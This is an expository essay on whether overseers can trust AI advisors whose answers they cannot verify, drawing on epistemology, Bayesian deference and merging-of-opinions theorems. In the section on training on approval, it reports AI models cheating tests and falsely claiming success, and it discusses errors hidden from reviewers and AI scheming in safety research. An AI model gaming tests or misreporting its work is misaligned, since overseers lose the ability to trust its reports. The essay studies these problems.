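# Deferring to AI advisors whose answers overseers cannot check

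## Why the most useful advice seems the hardest to check

People have long acted on the word of doctors, forecasters and engineers whose reasoning they could not follow. AI systems now give such advice too, and on a growing number of questions no human expert can match them. The *overseer* is the person or institution deciding whether to act on advice, and the *advisor* is the system or person giving it. An overseer *defers* when she acts on the advisor's answer or probabilities instead of her own. She *checks* when she uses a procedure that would probably accept a competent, truthful advisor and probably reject one that is neither. She has most to gain from advice on questions she cannot answer herself, but those seem to be the questions on which she cannot tell good advice from bad.

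On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859. As Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof came as millions of lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge first said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

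A number theorist who read the news that Friday could not have found the proof herself, and reading it at ten pages a day would take her more than sixteen years. Yet by Saturday she had good reason to believe the theorem, because the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two of the main bodies behind Lean and its mathematics, had confirmed it. Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). People are left with the much smaller job of checking that the theorem in the file is the one Riemann stated. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof ought to give people insight and that AI proofs of this kind give none. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but an overseer doesn't need that insight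 to know whether she can rely on the theorem.

Few questions have a tool like Lean, which checks proofs line by line. Suppose the same woman asks an AI system which of two treatments to take, or a government asks one whether a new model is safe to release. The answer may be just as far beyond what they could work out themselves, but no program can check each step of it.

### The argument and its weak point

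The worry can take the form of a short argument:

1. Advice has value to an overseer only if it changes what she would do.
2. It changes what she would do only if she could not have learned the answer without it.
3. She can check an answer only if she could have learned it without the advisor.
4. So she cannot check any advice that has value to her.

A second opinion that agrees with the first may still be worth paying for, but its value lay in the chance that it would disagree, so this is only a minor objection to the first premise. The main difficulty is the phrase "could have learned", which must mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3 for the conclusion to follow.

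Premise 2 is plausible if the phrase means that she would not have reached the answer by herself, before the deadline, at a price worth paying. Nearly all the advice that people pay for is like that. But premise 3 is then false, because the number theorist could check the proof even though she could not have found it. If the phrase instead means that she could not have reached the answer by any method, however long it took, premise 3 holds for her, since a computer could in principle list every possible Lean file in order of length and test each one until it reached a proof. But premise 2 then fails, because the advice was valuable even though she could have learned the answer without Claude, given more time than the universe is likely to last.

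So the argument as it stands relies on an ambiguity. I don't think this makes the worry empty, because for some questions every way of learning the answer may be unavailable at the same time.

Overseers can check some advice by waiting. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether the prediction was right, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. The answer may come too late for the decision at hand, but it may still help the overseer decide how far to trust the same advisor next time.

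An overseer can also get help from another expert, a rival advisor or a machine. The number theorist is confident because she has such help and trusts the people who maintain Lean. People also disagree about whether checking an answer with this help is generally easier than finding it.

Good advice can also make overseers less likely to check answers that they could check. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that advice can make final decisions worse, using a model of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as far as its value to them justifies the effort. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a right decision is worth $100 and a wrong one nothing, the overseer starts with a 50 percent chance of being right, and a check that settles the question costs $30. Without an advisor, she pays for the check, because a certain $70 is better than an expected $50, and she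 is always right. With an advisor that is right 80 percent of the time, following the advice is worth $80 on average and checking still leaves her with $70, so she stops checking and is wrong one time in five. She is better off on average, but anyone who bears the consequences of her decisions without paying for her checks is worse off. The paper therefore recommends that audits of deployed systems record how much people still test and look up, as well as what they finally decide.

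### Doctors, mechanics and rival experts

The problem is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides* (in W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation), Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance could be a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates concludes that a man who had only this knowledge could not tell a real doctor from a pretender. He would have to judge whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether what he does is right, which only another doctor could do. Socrates adds that craftsmen can usually recognize only others in their own craft.

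This is a very strong form of premise 3, that one must already have an art to check it. Socrates says little about the patient, who can notice whether she gets better. Goldman's reply to the skeptic starts from this kind of observation. An untrained person may not know how to fix an air conditioner, but she can watch somebody work on it and see that it runs again. If the repairer succeeds repeatedly, on problems with many possible wrong answers, luck becomes a poor explanation.

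Sometimes, however, even the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was good. When a repaired car starts again, the owner still can't tell whether it needed the expensive parts. Economists use the term *credence goods*, which goes back to work by Darby and Karni in 1973, for products and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) describes a laboratory version in which a customer has a problem but does not know whether it is mild or serious. An expert receives a diagnosis, recommends a basic or a sophisticated solution and names a price, and the customer accepts or refuses. The customer finds out if the expert applies the basic solution to a serious problem, because it fails, but never finds out if the expert charges for the sophisticated solution to a mild one.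 About 60 percent of experts exaggerated when they saw a mild case, only about 5 percent were honest throughout even when it cost them money, and customers accepted roughly 80 percent of the high-priced offers. Customers still came out with a positive surplus on average, so accepting was not foolish, but they could not tell afterward whether they had needed the sophisticated solution.

Goldman's own problem concerns a novice facing two experts who disagree. He assumes she lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. She can still consider how the experts argue, how many others agree with each, their credentials and what third parties say about their competence, their interests, and their track records. Interests can matter a great deal. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions,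 against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to such cases. The usual grounds for believing a stranger, chiefly that people mostly speak to inform, are weak when the speaker knows far more than the listener and may want something different.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that using Goldman's evidence well already takes expertise. A well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who debates poorly. A consensus counts only if its members reached it independently enough, and how much scientists should rely on one another varies by field in ways that outsiders are badly placed to judge. Levy accepts that people use these signs, but he thinks they use them to extend trust from sources they already trust, which doesn't help someone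 who trusts the wrong ones. His objection seems to me strong against debate and consensus, but weaker where an expert predicts what anyone can later check. Goldman too thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence.

### Bayes' rule and the score in bits

How far should a recommendation move the person who hears it? Bayes' rule answers this once she has some probabilities to start from. Her odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal her odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

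odds after = odds before × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

In a small example from Vranceanu and colleagues, one problem in three is serious. The expert always recognizes a serious problem but mistakes a mild one for serious 20 percent of the time. The prior odds of a serious problem are 1 to 2 and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, so an expert who sees signs of a serious problem should put the odds at 5 to 2, a probability of 71 percent.

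The customer hears only the recommendation. Suppose that experts exaggerate 60 percent of the cases that look mild to them, as in the experiment. They then give the expensive recommendation for 68 percent of mild problems, because they mistake 20 percent for serious ones and deliberately exaggerate 60 percent of the remaining 80 percent. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and an expensive recommendation raises her probability that the problem is serious only from 33 to 42 percent. If she refused every expensive recommendation, she would never pay for work she did not need, but in 42 percent of those refusals she would be turning away an advisor who was right. Turning away a good advisor is a *false rejection*. Rejecting everyone avoids bad advisors but does not count as a check, and much of the difficulty in testing advisors is keeping both kinds of error low at once.

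The same arithmetic shows when a second opinion is worth having. Suppose each of two experts endorses a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. An overseer who starts at even odds moves to 4 to 1 after one endorsement, and to 16 to 1 after a second if the experts reached their views separately. If the second expert simply repeats the first, he would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so the likelihood ratio for his agreement is 1 and she stays at 4 to 1. Goldman shows that the second opinion also adds nothing when its holder only sometimes follows the first expert, as long as he is equally likely to follow whether the first expert is right or wrong.

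Most advisors answer many questions, and the rule extends to the whole series of answers. Suppose that every evening an advisor and an overseer each state the probability of rain the next day. Such forecasts depend on a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of wet and dry days before any are observed. Someone who treats each day's weather as a fair coin flip gives every ten-day sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. To forecast tomorrow's weather, she discards the sequences that don't match the days so far and calculates what share of the remaining probability belongs to sequences with rain tomorrow.

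A forecast's score in bits is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually happened. A probability of one half gives a score of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and zero gives an infinite score. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster minimizes her expected score by stating the probabilities she really holds. The scores over a sequence add up to log₂(1/*P*), where *P* is the probability that her prior gave to the whole sequence.

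After ten wet days, an advisor who gave rain a 90 percent chance every evening has a total penalty of about 1.5 bits, and an overseer who gave it 50 percent has a penalty of 10. The difference of 8.5 bits is the advisor's *cumulative advantage*. Under Bayes' rule, each bit doubles the odds favoring the advisor's way of forecasting over hers, so ten days have multiplied those odds by about 360. If she began at 1,000 to 1 against the advisor, she is now at just under 3 to 1 against.

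### What makes an advisor worth deferring to

A good score on rain does not yet tell her when to hand over a decision. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, define deference directly in terms of decisions, building on a literature that goes back to I. J. Good's work in 1967 on when to seek information before deciding. An overseer defers to an advisor if, for every decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well using the advisor's probabilities as using her own. They call this condition Value. Write π for her probabilities and S for the strategy of taking whichever option looks best by the advisor's probabilities, whatever those turn out to be. Then Value requires

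E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O), for every option O in every decision problem.

Two of their examples illustrate the definition. In both, exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, and the overseer thinks them equally likely. She can bet on either, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so she expects to gain 0 from either bet. The first advisor will assign a probability of 0.9 to *a* if *a* is true, and 0.8 to *b* if *b* is true. She should defer to this advisor, because she wins every time if she lets it choose. The second advisor will assign 0.8 to whichever of the two is false, so she loses every time if she lets it choose.

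A simpler rule would have the overseer adopt whatever probabilities the advisor has. This rule fails when the advisor is modest, meaning less than certain that its own opinions are the ones worth following. Once the overseer supposes that they are, she is certain of this and the advisor is not, so she cannot have copied its opinions exactly. The usual repair is to adopt the opinions the advisor would have if it also learned that its opinions are the ones worth following. Dorst and colleagues show that an overseer can obey the repaired rule while regarding the advisor as reliably wrong, as with the second advisor above, whereas Value rules this out. They also prove that Value is equivalent to expecting the advisor's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

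The definition uses the overseer's own expectation, so if she mistakes the second advisor for the first, she satisfies Value and still loses all her bets. Deference can therefore be perfectly reasonable given what she believes, even without a check, but she can use a check to find out whether her beliefs are accurate. Deference can also be local, as when people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

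Philosophers disagree about how completely to defer to a better judge. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out an argument by Joseph Raz for total deference. Someone who defers except when they hold their own view too strongly will make mistakes at the judge's rate when they defer and at their own, higher rate when they don't. Lackey objects that total deference leaves no way to reject testimony that is plainly false or outrageous. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes a similar point that if a forecaster is confident it will rain eggplants tomorrow, we should conclude that she has gone mad. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that users defer to a proven AI system by default, but hold back when the question lies outside the domain in which it has proved reliable, when it shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees,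 or when the user has evidence that it plausibly did not consider.

Rejecting advice that sounds absurd seems sensible for eggplants, because everyone knows a good deal about rain. It is less safe on a question where the overseer knows little. The more an advisor knows that she doesn't, the more often its correct answers will sound absurd to her, and if she rejects them for that reason, she will lose some of the best advice she gets.

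### More data, better inference, more computation

Elga distinguishes deferring to an advisor's information from deferring to her judgment in drawing conclusions from it. A sober weather forecaster with satellite pictures may have better information and judgment than her listener, while a drunk one has the pictures but misreads them. A good forecaster may also lack a fact that her listener has. In Elga's example, the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should then adopt the probability of rain that the forecaster would have if she knew about the seeding.

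Neither advantage quite describes the Riemann proof. Claude had no observations that number theorists lacked, and Lean accepts only steps that follow by rules anyone can inspect. The proof took an enormous amount of work, which makes more computation a third source of advantage. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this advantage. An ideal Bayesian reasoner already gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what she knows, so she could never learn anything from a proof, as real reasoners can.

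An overseer has to check each of the advisor's advantages in a different way. If the advisor has data she lacks, it can share the data, and she can draw her own conclusions as long as she trusts that the data are genuine. If it draws better inferences from data they both have, that skill is harder to share and may show up only as a better score over many forecasts. If its advantage comes from a long computation, the computation may produce a proof or something else that a machine can check, but sometimes it produces only the answer.

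### How training on approval hides errors

AI companies train their systems partly on human approval, which makes the outputs people like more common. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the remaining errors will gather where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose reviewers notice 80 of every 100 errors and miss the other 20, and training removes nine in ten of the kind they notice. The advisor now makes 28 errors where it used to make 100, but reviewers catch only 29 percent of them, down from 80 percent. The kind they miss may even become more common, since a convincing wrong answer gets the same approval as a right one.

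Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine proposals to hand safety research to AI agents. The research would ultimately estimate how likely it is that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Some parts of the work, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Other parts do not, and people make systematic errors in judging them. These parts include deciding how much a test in artificial conditions reveals about behavior in real ones, and how to combine many results that rest on the same assumptions. Agents that share weights and training data will also tend to share mistakes. As with the guru and his disciples, a hundred agents that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

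This argument is about what training tends to do, and it doesn't require an agent that wants to deceive anyone. It doesn't measure how many errors get through, which would be hard to do because people can't count errors they haven't found. The cited figures are for errors that people did catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

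In most sciences, people can be wrong for a while without serious harm. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light, until later experiments and a better theory corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety researchers can count on having time to correct their errors. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company may deploy a dangerous system, and the harm could be catastrophic by the time the overseer learns that the advice was bad.

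## Theorems on when two observers come to agree

An overseer who cannot check a forecast today can often see the outcome later. Suppose she and her advisor start from different priors but see the same events for years. If their forecasts must converge, she will eventually forecast as well as the advisor and no longer need to consult it.

*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) traces the idea that forecasts converge as evidence accumulates back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem about it in 1962. *Change My View?* (2026) connects the theorem with what Nielsen and Stewart call the optimistic thesis about learning, that rational people who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it requires a condition on what the two people believed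 at the start.

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem covers the opposite case, in which people share a prior but have seen different evidence. If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. An overseer and an AI system have little reason to share a prior, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem fits them better.

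### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

Let *x*₁, *x*₂, … be the outcomes, such as wet and dry days, and write *P* for the overseer's prior and *Q* for the advisor's. After *n* outcomes, each of them has a probability for every event *E* that might still happen. The theorem concerns the largest gap between these probabilities:

*d*ₙ = sup over *E* of | *P*(*E* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *Q*(*E* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) |

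The events include rain tomorrow, rain on ten of the next thirty days, and events that no one could ever finish observing, such as rain on more than half of all days in the long run. If *d*ₙ is 0, the two observers agree on the probability of every event. If it is 1, they disagree as much as possible, as when one is certain of an event that the other thinks impossible.

The condition is *absolute continuity*, written *Q* ≪ *P*. Whatever the overseer's prior gives probability zero, the advisor's must give probability zero too. She may think the advisor's favorite hypothesis extremely unlikely, but she must not have ruled it out. The theorem then states:

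If *Q* ≪ *P*, then *d*ₙ → 0 with *Q*-probability 1.

The last phrase means that the advisor is certain the gap will close. The overseer is also certain of this if the condition holds in both directions, meaning that neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible.

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) points out that *Q* can be another person's opinion, which makes the theorem about agreement, or the process that produces the data, which makes it about accuracy. In the second case, an overseer who has not ruled out the truth will eventually forecast as well as someone who knew it all along. The paper also shows that the theorem's condition, *Q* ≪ *P*, is close to necessary. It must hold if the overseer gives every finite sequence positive probability and her forecasts merge with the advisor's.

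### Why the likelihood ratio settles down

The proof follows a single number, the probability that the advisor's prior gave to the outcomes so far, divided by the probability that the overseer's gave them:

*Z*ₙ = *Q*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) / *P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Its logarithm to base 2 is the advisor's cumulative advantage in bits.

The overseer expects this ratio to stay the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose the ratio is 1 today, and she gives rain tomorrow a 50 percent chance while the advisor gives it 90 percent. Rain would raise the ratio to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a dry day would lower it to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. She thinks these are equally likely, so her expected value for tomorrow's ratio is also 1.

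The overseer is certain that the ratio will approach some finite number, because by her odds it behaves like the winnings in a fair game that can never fall below zero. If the ratio kept swinging between 1 and 2 forever, someone betting at those odds could repeatedly buy at 1 and sell at 2, and a fair game allows no such reliable profit. By absolute continuity, the advisor must give zero probability to anything the overseer gives zero probability, including the ratio growing without limit. The advisor also gives zero probability to the ratio shrinking to zero, and is therefore certain that it will settle at a finite number above zero.

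Once the ratio has almost stopped moving, the two forecasts must be almost the same, since any serious disagreement about the future would move it again. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in an online series on quantitative economics, gives the exact relation, in which *Z* is the value the ratio finally approaches:

*d*ₙ = E_*P*[ |*Z* − *Z*ₙ| given the data so far ] / (2*Z*ₙ)

The numerator is how far the overseer expects the ratio to be from its final value, and it shrinks to zero. The denominator approaches a positive number, so the gap closes. Measured in bits, the advisor's lead over the overseer may become large, but it can't keep growing forever.

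### A coin that ends the disagreement and one that doesn't

Suppose an advisor is certain that a bent coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The overseer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the advisor is right and a 99 percent chance that the coin lands heads 30 percent of the time. She therefore starts by putting the chance of heads on the next toss at about 30 percent, and *d*₀ is 0.99.

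Each head multiplies her odds on the advisor's hypothesis by 0.75/0.30 = 2.5, and each tail by 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. After 15 heads and 5 tails, her odds have grown by a factor of about 5,400, from 1:99 to 55:1. She now puts the chance of heads at 74 percent, and the gap over the whole future has fallen to about 0.02. The likelihood ratio between the advisor's prior and hers is 98 and can never pass 100, because her prior gave every sequence at least one hundredth of the probability that the advisor's gave it.

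Without the 1 percent, she is certain that the figure is 30 percent, and updating by Bayes' rule never changes her estimate. She and the advisor will differ by 45 percentage points on every toss, however many they see. *d*ₙ also stays at 1, because the advisor is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 75 percent and she is certain that it won't.

Few people are that stubborn, but an overseer who learns from every toss may still never agree with the advisor. QuantEcon considers two people who don't know a coin's chance of heads. Suppose the advisor thinks every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, while the overseer thinks every value from 0 to 50 percent is equally likely and rules out anything higher. If the true chance is below 50 percent, their forecasts converge. If it is 75 percent and they see 75 heads in 100 tosses, the advisor puts the chance of another head at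 about 75 percent. The overseer puts it at about 49 percent, and no further evidence can move her above 50 percent.

The theorem applies in one direction here, because the advisor has ruled out nothing that the overseer thinks possible. She is therefore certain that they will come to agree, while the advisor gives that only an even chance. Her certainty comes from her prior, which may itself prevent the evidence from bringing them to agree. After seeing 75 heads in 100 tosses, a sensible person in her place would notice that her prior had given that result less than one chance in a million and would start again with a broader prior, although Bayes' rule does not include this step.

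### Whether the need to defer goes away

The overseer has less reason to defer as data accumulate where the theorem applies, because once the advisor's probabilities match hers, she gains nothing by acting on the advisor's. If it doesn't apply, she may always believe the advisor is wrong, even if it is right.

An overseer can easily guarantee the condition, though, by giving some small probability, say 1 percent, to the hypothesis that the advisor's way of forecasting is correct. Her new prior then rules out only what the advisor's prior also rules out. She doesn't need to understand how the advisor reaches its forecasts, as long as she hears them and can compare them with what happens.

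This removes the disagreement, but she may still need the advisor. With the bent coin, she learns a number she can use by herself. With a system that forecasts the weather by methods she can't follow, she learns only that the system is good, and she will have to ask it again tomorrow evening. Merging can therefore mean either that she has learned what the advisor knows or that she has learned to defer to it, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two.

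Observers who disagree may still make the same decisions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of two forecasters, one who puts the chance of heads at a third and another who puts it at a quarter. Their probabilities never merge, but both always bet on tails, so they make the same mistakes.

Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, objects that the theorem's condition is too strict and that its conclusion is too weak. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except two strange events, and each gives a one-in-a-million chance to the event that the other rules out. The theorem then doesn't apply, although the two hardly differ. When it does apply, it describes only what a forecaster believes will happen. Vovk's version doesn't need the condition, and its conclusion isn't about a forecaster's beliefs. It adds a skeptic, who starts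 with one unit of play money against each forecaster, bets at that forecaster's odds and may never go into debt. He has a strategy that guarantees that either the two forecasts of the whole future converge or his winnings against at least one of the forecasters grow without limit.

When the forecasts are 30 and 75 percent, the skeptic bets against each forecaster in the direction of the other, sizing his bets so that the product of his two fortunes grows by about 25 percent on every toss, whichever way the coin lands. After 100 tosses, at least one of the fortunes must exceed 85,000. If three tosses in four are heads, it will be the one he won from the forecaster who said 30 percent. So an overseer can discover that one of two advisors is badly wrong, and usually which one, without knowing anything about coins. But if the advisors' forecasts agree, the skeptic wins nothing, even if both are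 wrong.

### Forecasts of tomorrow and forecasts of forever

Blackwell and Dubins's kind of agreement is now called *strong merging* because it covers every event in an unending future. In 1994, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed a weaker kind, called *weak merging*. The gap between the two observers' probabilities shrinks to zero for events within any fixed period, such as the next ten days, but it need not shrink for the future as a whole.

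The difference can be large. QuantEcon gives an example in which one person expects a coin to land heads about 11 percent of the time and another expects about 89 percent, but neither rules out any other rate. If the true rate is 65 percent, the gaps between their expectations, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Tosses seen | Gap on the next toss | Average gap over the whole future |
|---|---|---|
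| 100 | 6.4 | 52 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 6 |

After 500 tosses, the two observers would give almost the same odds on the next toss, but they would still differ by about 26 points on some long-run events.

Neither observer will ever merge strongly with an advisor who knows that the figure is 65 percent, because both have spread their belief smoothly over all the possible values, which gives any exact value probability zero. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014) describes an observer of this kind, who learns to forecast the next toss as if he knew the coin but always gives probability zero to its actual long-run frequency. No prior can solve this for every coin. To merge strongly with a given coin, a prior has to give positive probability to that coin's exact value, and it can do this only for a list of values, while there are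 more values between 0 and 1 than any list can hold. A universal prior, which mixes all computable ways of predicting, merges strongly with every computable coin, but not with the rest.

How much this matters depends on the advice. Weak merging is enough for someone who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that an even weaker kind, which allows bad forecasts on a vanishing share of days, is enough for decisions that are close to the best possible on average over a long enough period. Their result assumes that the stakes on any one day stay within fixed limits, so it is less reassuring for an overseer who could lose everything on one of the bad days.

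Long-range advice requires closer agreement than short-range advice. Suppose an advisor thinks a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, and the overseer thinks 1 in 100,000. Their forecasts for tomorrow differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but over thirty years the advisor's figure implies a 67 percent chance of failure and the overseer's about 10 percent. Weak merging would eventually close this gap too, since thirty years is a fixed period, but agreement about tomorrow doesn't show that the gap has closed. For a question with no end date, such as whether a store of nuclear waste will ever leak, the overseer needs strong merging, or at least agreement on that particular event.

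Both kinds of merging hold "with probability 1", so either can fail on some sequences, and the theorems don't identify which. This is a problem for an overseer, who sees only one sequence. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, address it for priors that a computer can calculate. They show that two standard definitions of a random sequence can be restated in terms of whether forecasts of the next outcome merge along that sequence.

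### How long it takes, and with what data

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate of convergence. In the coin example, the gap over the whole future shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes about four times as many tosses, but that rate is specific to those priors and that coin. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins drawn from the prior of the person who expected few heads. After 2,000 tosses, the average gap was still 30 points. It closed most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4 percent of the time, a kind of coin the other person had thought extremely unlikely. A government that asks an AI system whether new models are safe to release may see only a few dozen releases rather than thousands.

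The gap can also widen at some steps. In one of the lecture's examples, with five possible outcomes, the first observation raises the expected gap from 20 points to 23 or more, and the second removes it. So if new evidence moves an overseer further from her advisor, she can't conclude from this that one of them is reasoning badly.

The theorem also requires both observers to see the same data. A forecaster with satellite pictures may keep predicting rain better than a listener who never sees them, even if both started from the same prior. The theorem also assumes ideal reasoners, so it doesn't cover an advisor whose advantage comes from a long computation.

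### Johnston's proposal for language models

Language models learn by predicting large amounts of text, and their users have spent their lives reading similar text. Johnston (2022), in *When can a mimic surprise you?*, suggested that this overlap might make a model's opinions merge with its user's. He considered systems that learn to predict text and then write by sampling from their predictions. If the user's expectations about ordinary text match the model's, she also knows what to expect from the text it writes.

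Merging of opinions would help an overseer with qualities that she can't measure directly. Suppose she has learned from long experience how often a book with 4.8 stars on Amazon is actually good. If the model's opinions have merged with hers and she tunes it to write 4.8-star books, they should be good about as often as she expects.

The condition is very hard to meet for whole texts. Her prior and the untrained model's would have to rule out exactly the same things, and nobody knows how to write down either one. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (2012) notes that priors often fail the condition in nonparametric problems, where the unknown is something like a whole curve rather than a few numbers, and the distribution of all possible books is surely harder than a curve. She also couldn't write most of the books herself, so she can't be expected to predict them word by word.

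Johnston answers that she may need to forecast only a few simple features of each text and can ignore the rest. In 2023 he reduced the problem to two features: whether a text looks right to her and whether it is true. These have only four combinations, so she can easily hold a prior that rules out no set of frequencies for them.

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 ordinary texts are true, and an overseer misjudges 1 percent of both the true and the false ones. Then 8,910 true texts and 10 false ones look right to her, so about 99.9 percent of the texts that look right are true. If she tunes the model to write only texts that look right to her, and tuning doesn't change their relative frequencies, she can rely on them just as much.

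How she tunes the model determines whether the proportions stay the same. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the model's original predictions. Ideally, tuning with this penalty removes the texts that look wrong and leaves the others in proportion. Without it, the model may drift toward whatever kind of false text most reliably looks right, which is the danger of training on approval. Johnston cites an experiment by Korbak and colleagues, who tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write code that compiles. Without the penalty, much more of the code compiled, but the programs became much shorter and simpler. The penalty kept the programs closer to what the model had originally written, though less of the code compiled.

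Johnston concedes that he doesn't know how fast a user and a model would converge in practice. He thinks the speed may differ between features, so a model might become very predictable at its task while its safety remained hard to predict. He gives his main claim a 45 percent chance of being roughly true and is pessimistic about ever proving safety properties this way. As a test, he proposes training one classifier on human texts and another on a model's texts, then comparing how well they label new texts from the model. If he is right, the difference in their performance should shrink as models improve.

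Moving to simple features helps an overseer who can't check answers less than it first seems to. To learn that 99.9 percent of the texts that look right are true, someone has to find out which ones are true, and people can do that only for questions they can check. The figure carries over to harder questions only if those questions resemble the easier ones, and the overseer is likely to misjudge more often where she knows least.

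### Advice that changes what happens

Johnston also describes a kind of goal for which his scheme fails even in theory. Suppose the user tunes a model to write books that persuade a randomly chosen reader of their thesis. Few ordinary books do this, and those that do cover all sorts of subjects. The tuned model might write only books arguing that the sky is blue. Every reader would agree with them, but the user's experience with persuasive books wouldn't have prepared her for this output. Whether a book persuades depends on the reader as well as the text, so tuning for persuasion favors the rare texts that persuade everyone.

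Merging concerns people who watch the same events, but an overseer asks for advice in order to change events. Suppose she and her advisor disagree about a new drug that no patient has yet taken. They can watch patients on the old drug until their forecasts for those patients are identical, and still disagree just as much about the new one. If the advisor warns against the new drug and she always follows its advice, neither will see the evidence that could show the warning was wrong.

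## How long an advisor can stay ahead of a universal learner

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't limit how far ahead the advisor can get before its forecasts and the overseer's agree, but a simpler result does. If the overseer spreads her belief over many ways of forecasting, and one of them is the advisor's, the advisor's cumulative advantage in bits can never exceed a limit that depends only on the weight she gave the advisor's way at the start. This holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so she doesn't need to assume anything about what produces them.

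### A mixture of all computable forecasters

Number the forecasters 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write μ₁(*x*), μ₂(*x*), … for the probabilities they give to a sequence *x* of wet and dry days. The overseer gives each forecaster a positive weight *w*(*i*), and the weights add up to at most 1. Her own probability for the sequence is the weighted sum

ξ(*x*) = *w*(1) μ₁(*x*) + *w*(2) μ₂(*x*) + …

She multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the outcomes so far, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Her forecast for tomorrow is the average of the forecasters' forecasts, using these weights. Forecasters that have done badly lose influence, but none drops out unless it gave zero probability to something that happened.

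In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed putting every forecasting method that a computer could carry out on the list. This is possible because each program is a finite string of symbols, so the programs can be listed in order of length. The result is a *universal prior*, which gives more weight to methods with shorter descriptions. In the version that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines, the weight is 2^−*K*(*i*), where *K*(*i*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the number *i*. Each extra bit halves the weight. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes the universal prior of a sequence as roughly the chance that a computer running random bits as its program produces output that begins with that sequence. A particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million tries.

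### The bound in two lines

Let *w* be the weight on the advisor's method and μ(*x*) the probability that the method gave to the outcomes. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is *w* μ(*x*). So

ξ(*x*) ≥ *w* μ(*x*), and therefore

log₂(1/ξ(*x*)) ≤ log₂(1/μ(*x*)) + log₂(1/*w*).

The left side is the overseer's total score, and the first term on the right is the advisor's. Lower scores are better, so the overseer never trails the advisor by more than log₂(1/*w*) bits. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof. With Solomonoff's weights, the limit is about the length of the shortest program for the advisor's method, a result that *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) also derives.

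The limit on an advisor's lead holds even if the world is not computable, as long as the advisor's method is. If no program could generate the weather, the universal prior might forecast it badly, but no program could beat the prior by more bits than the program's own length.
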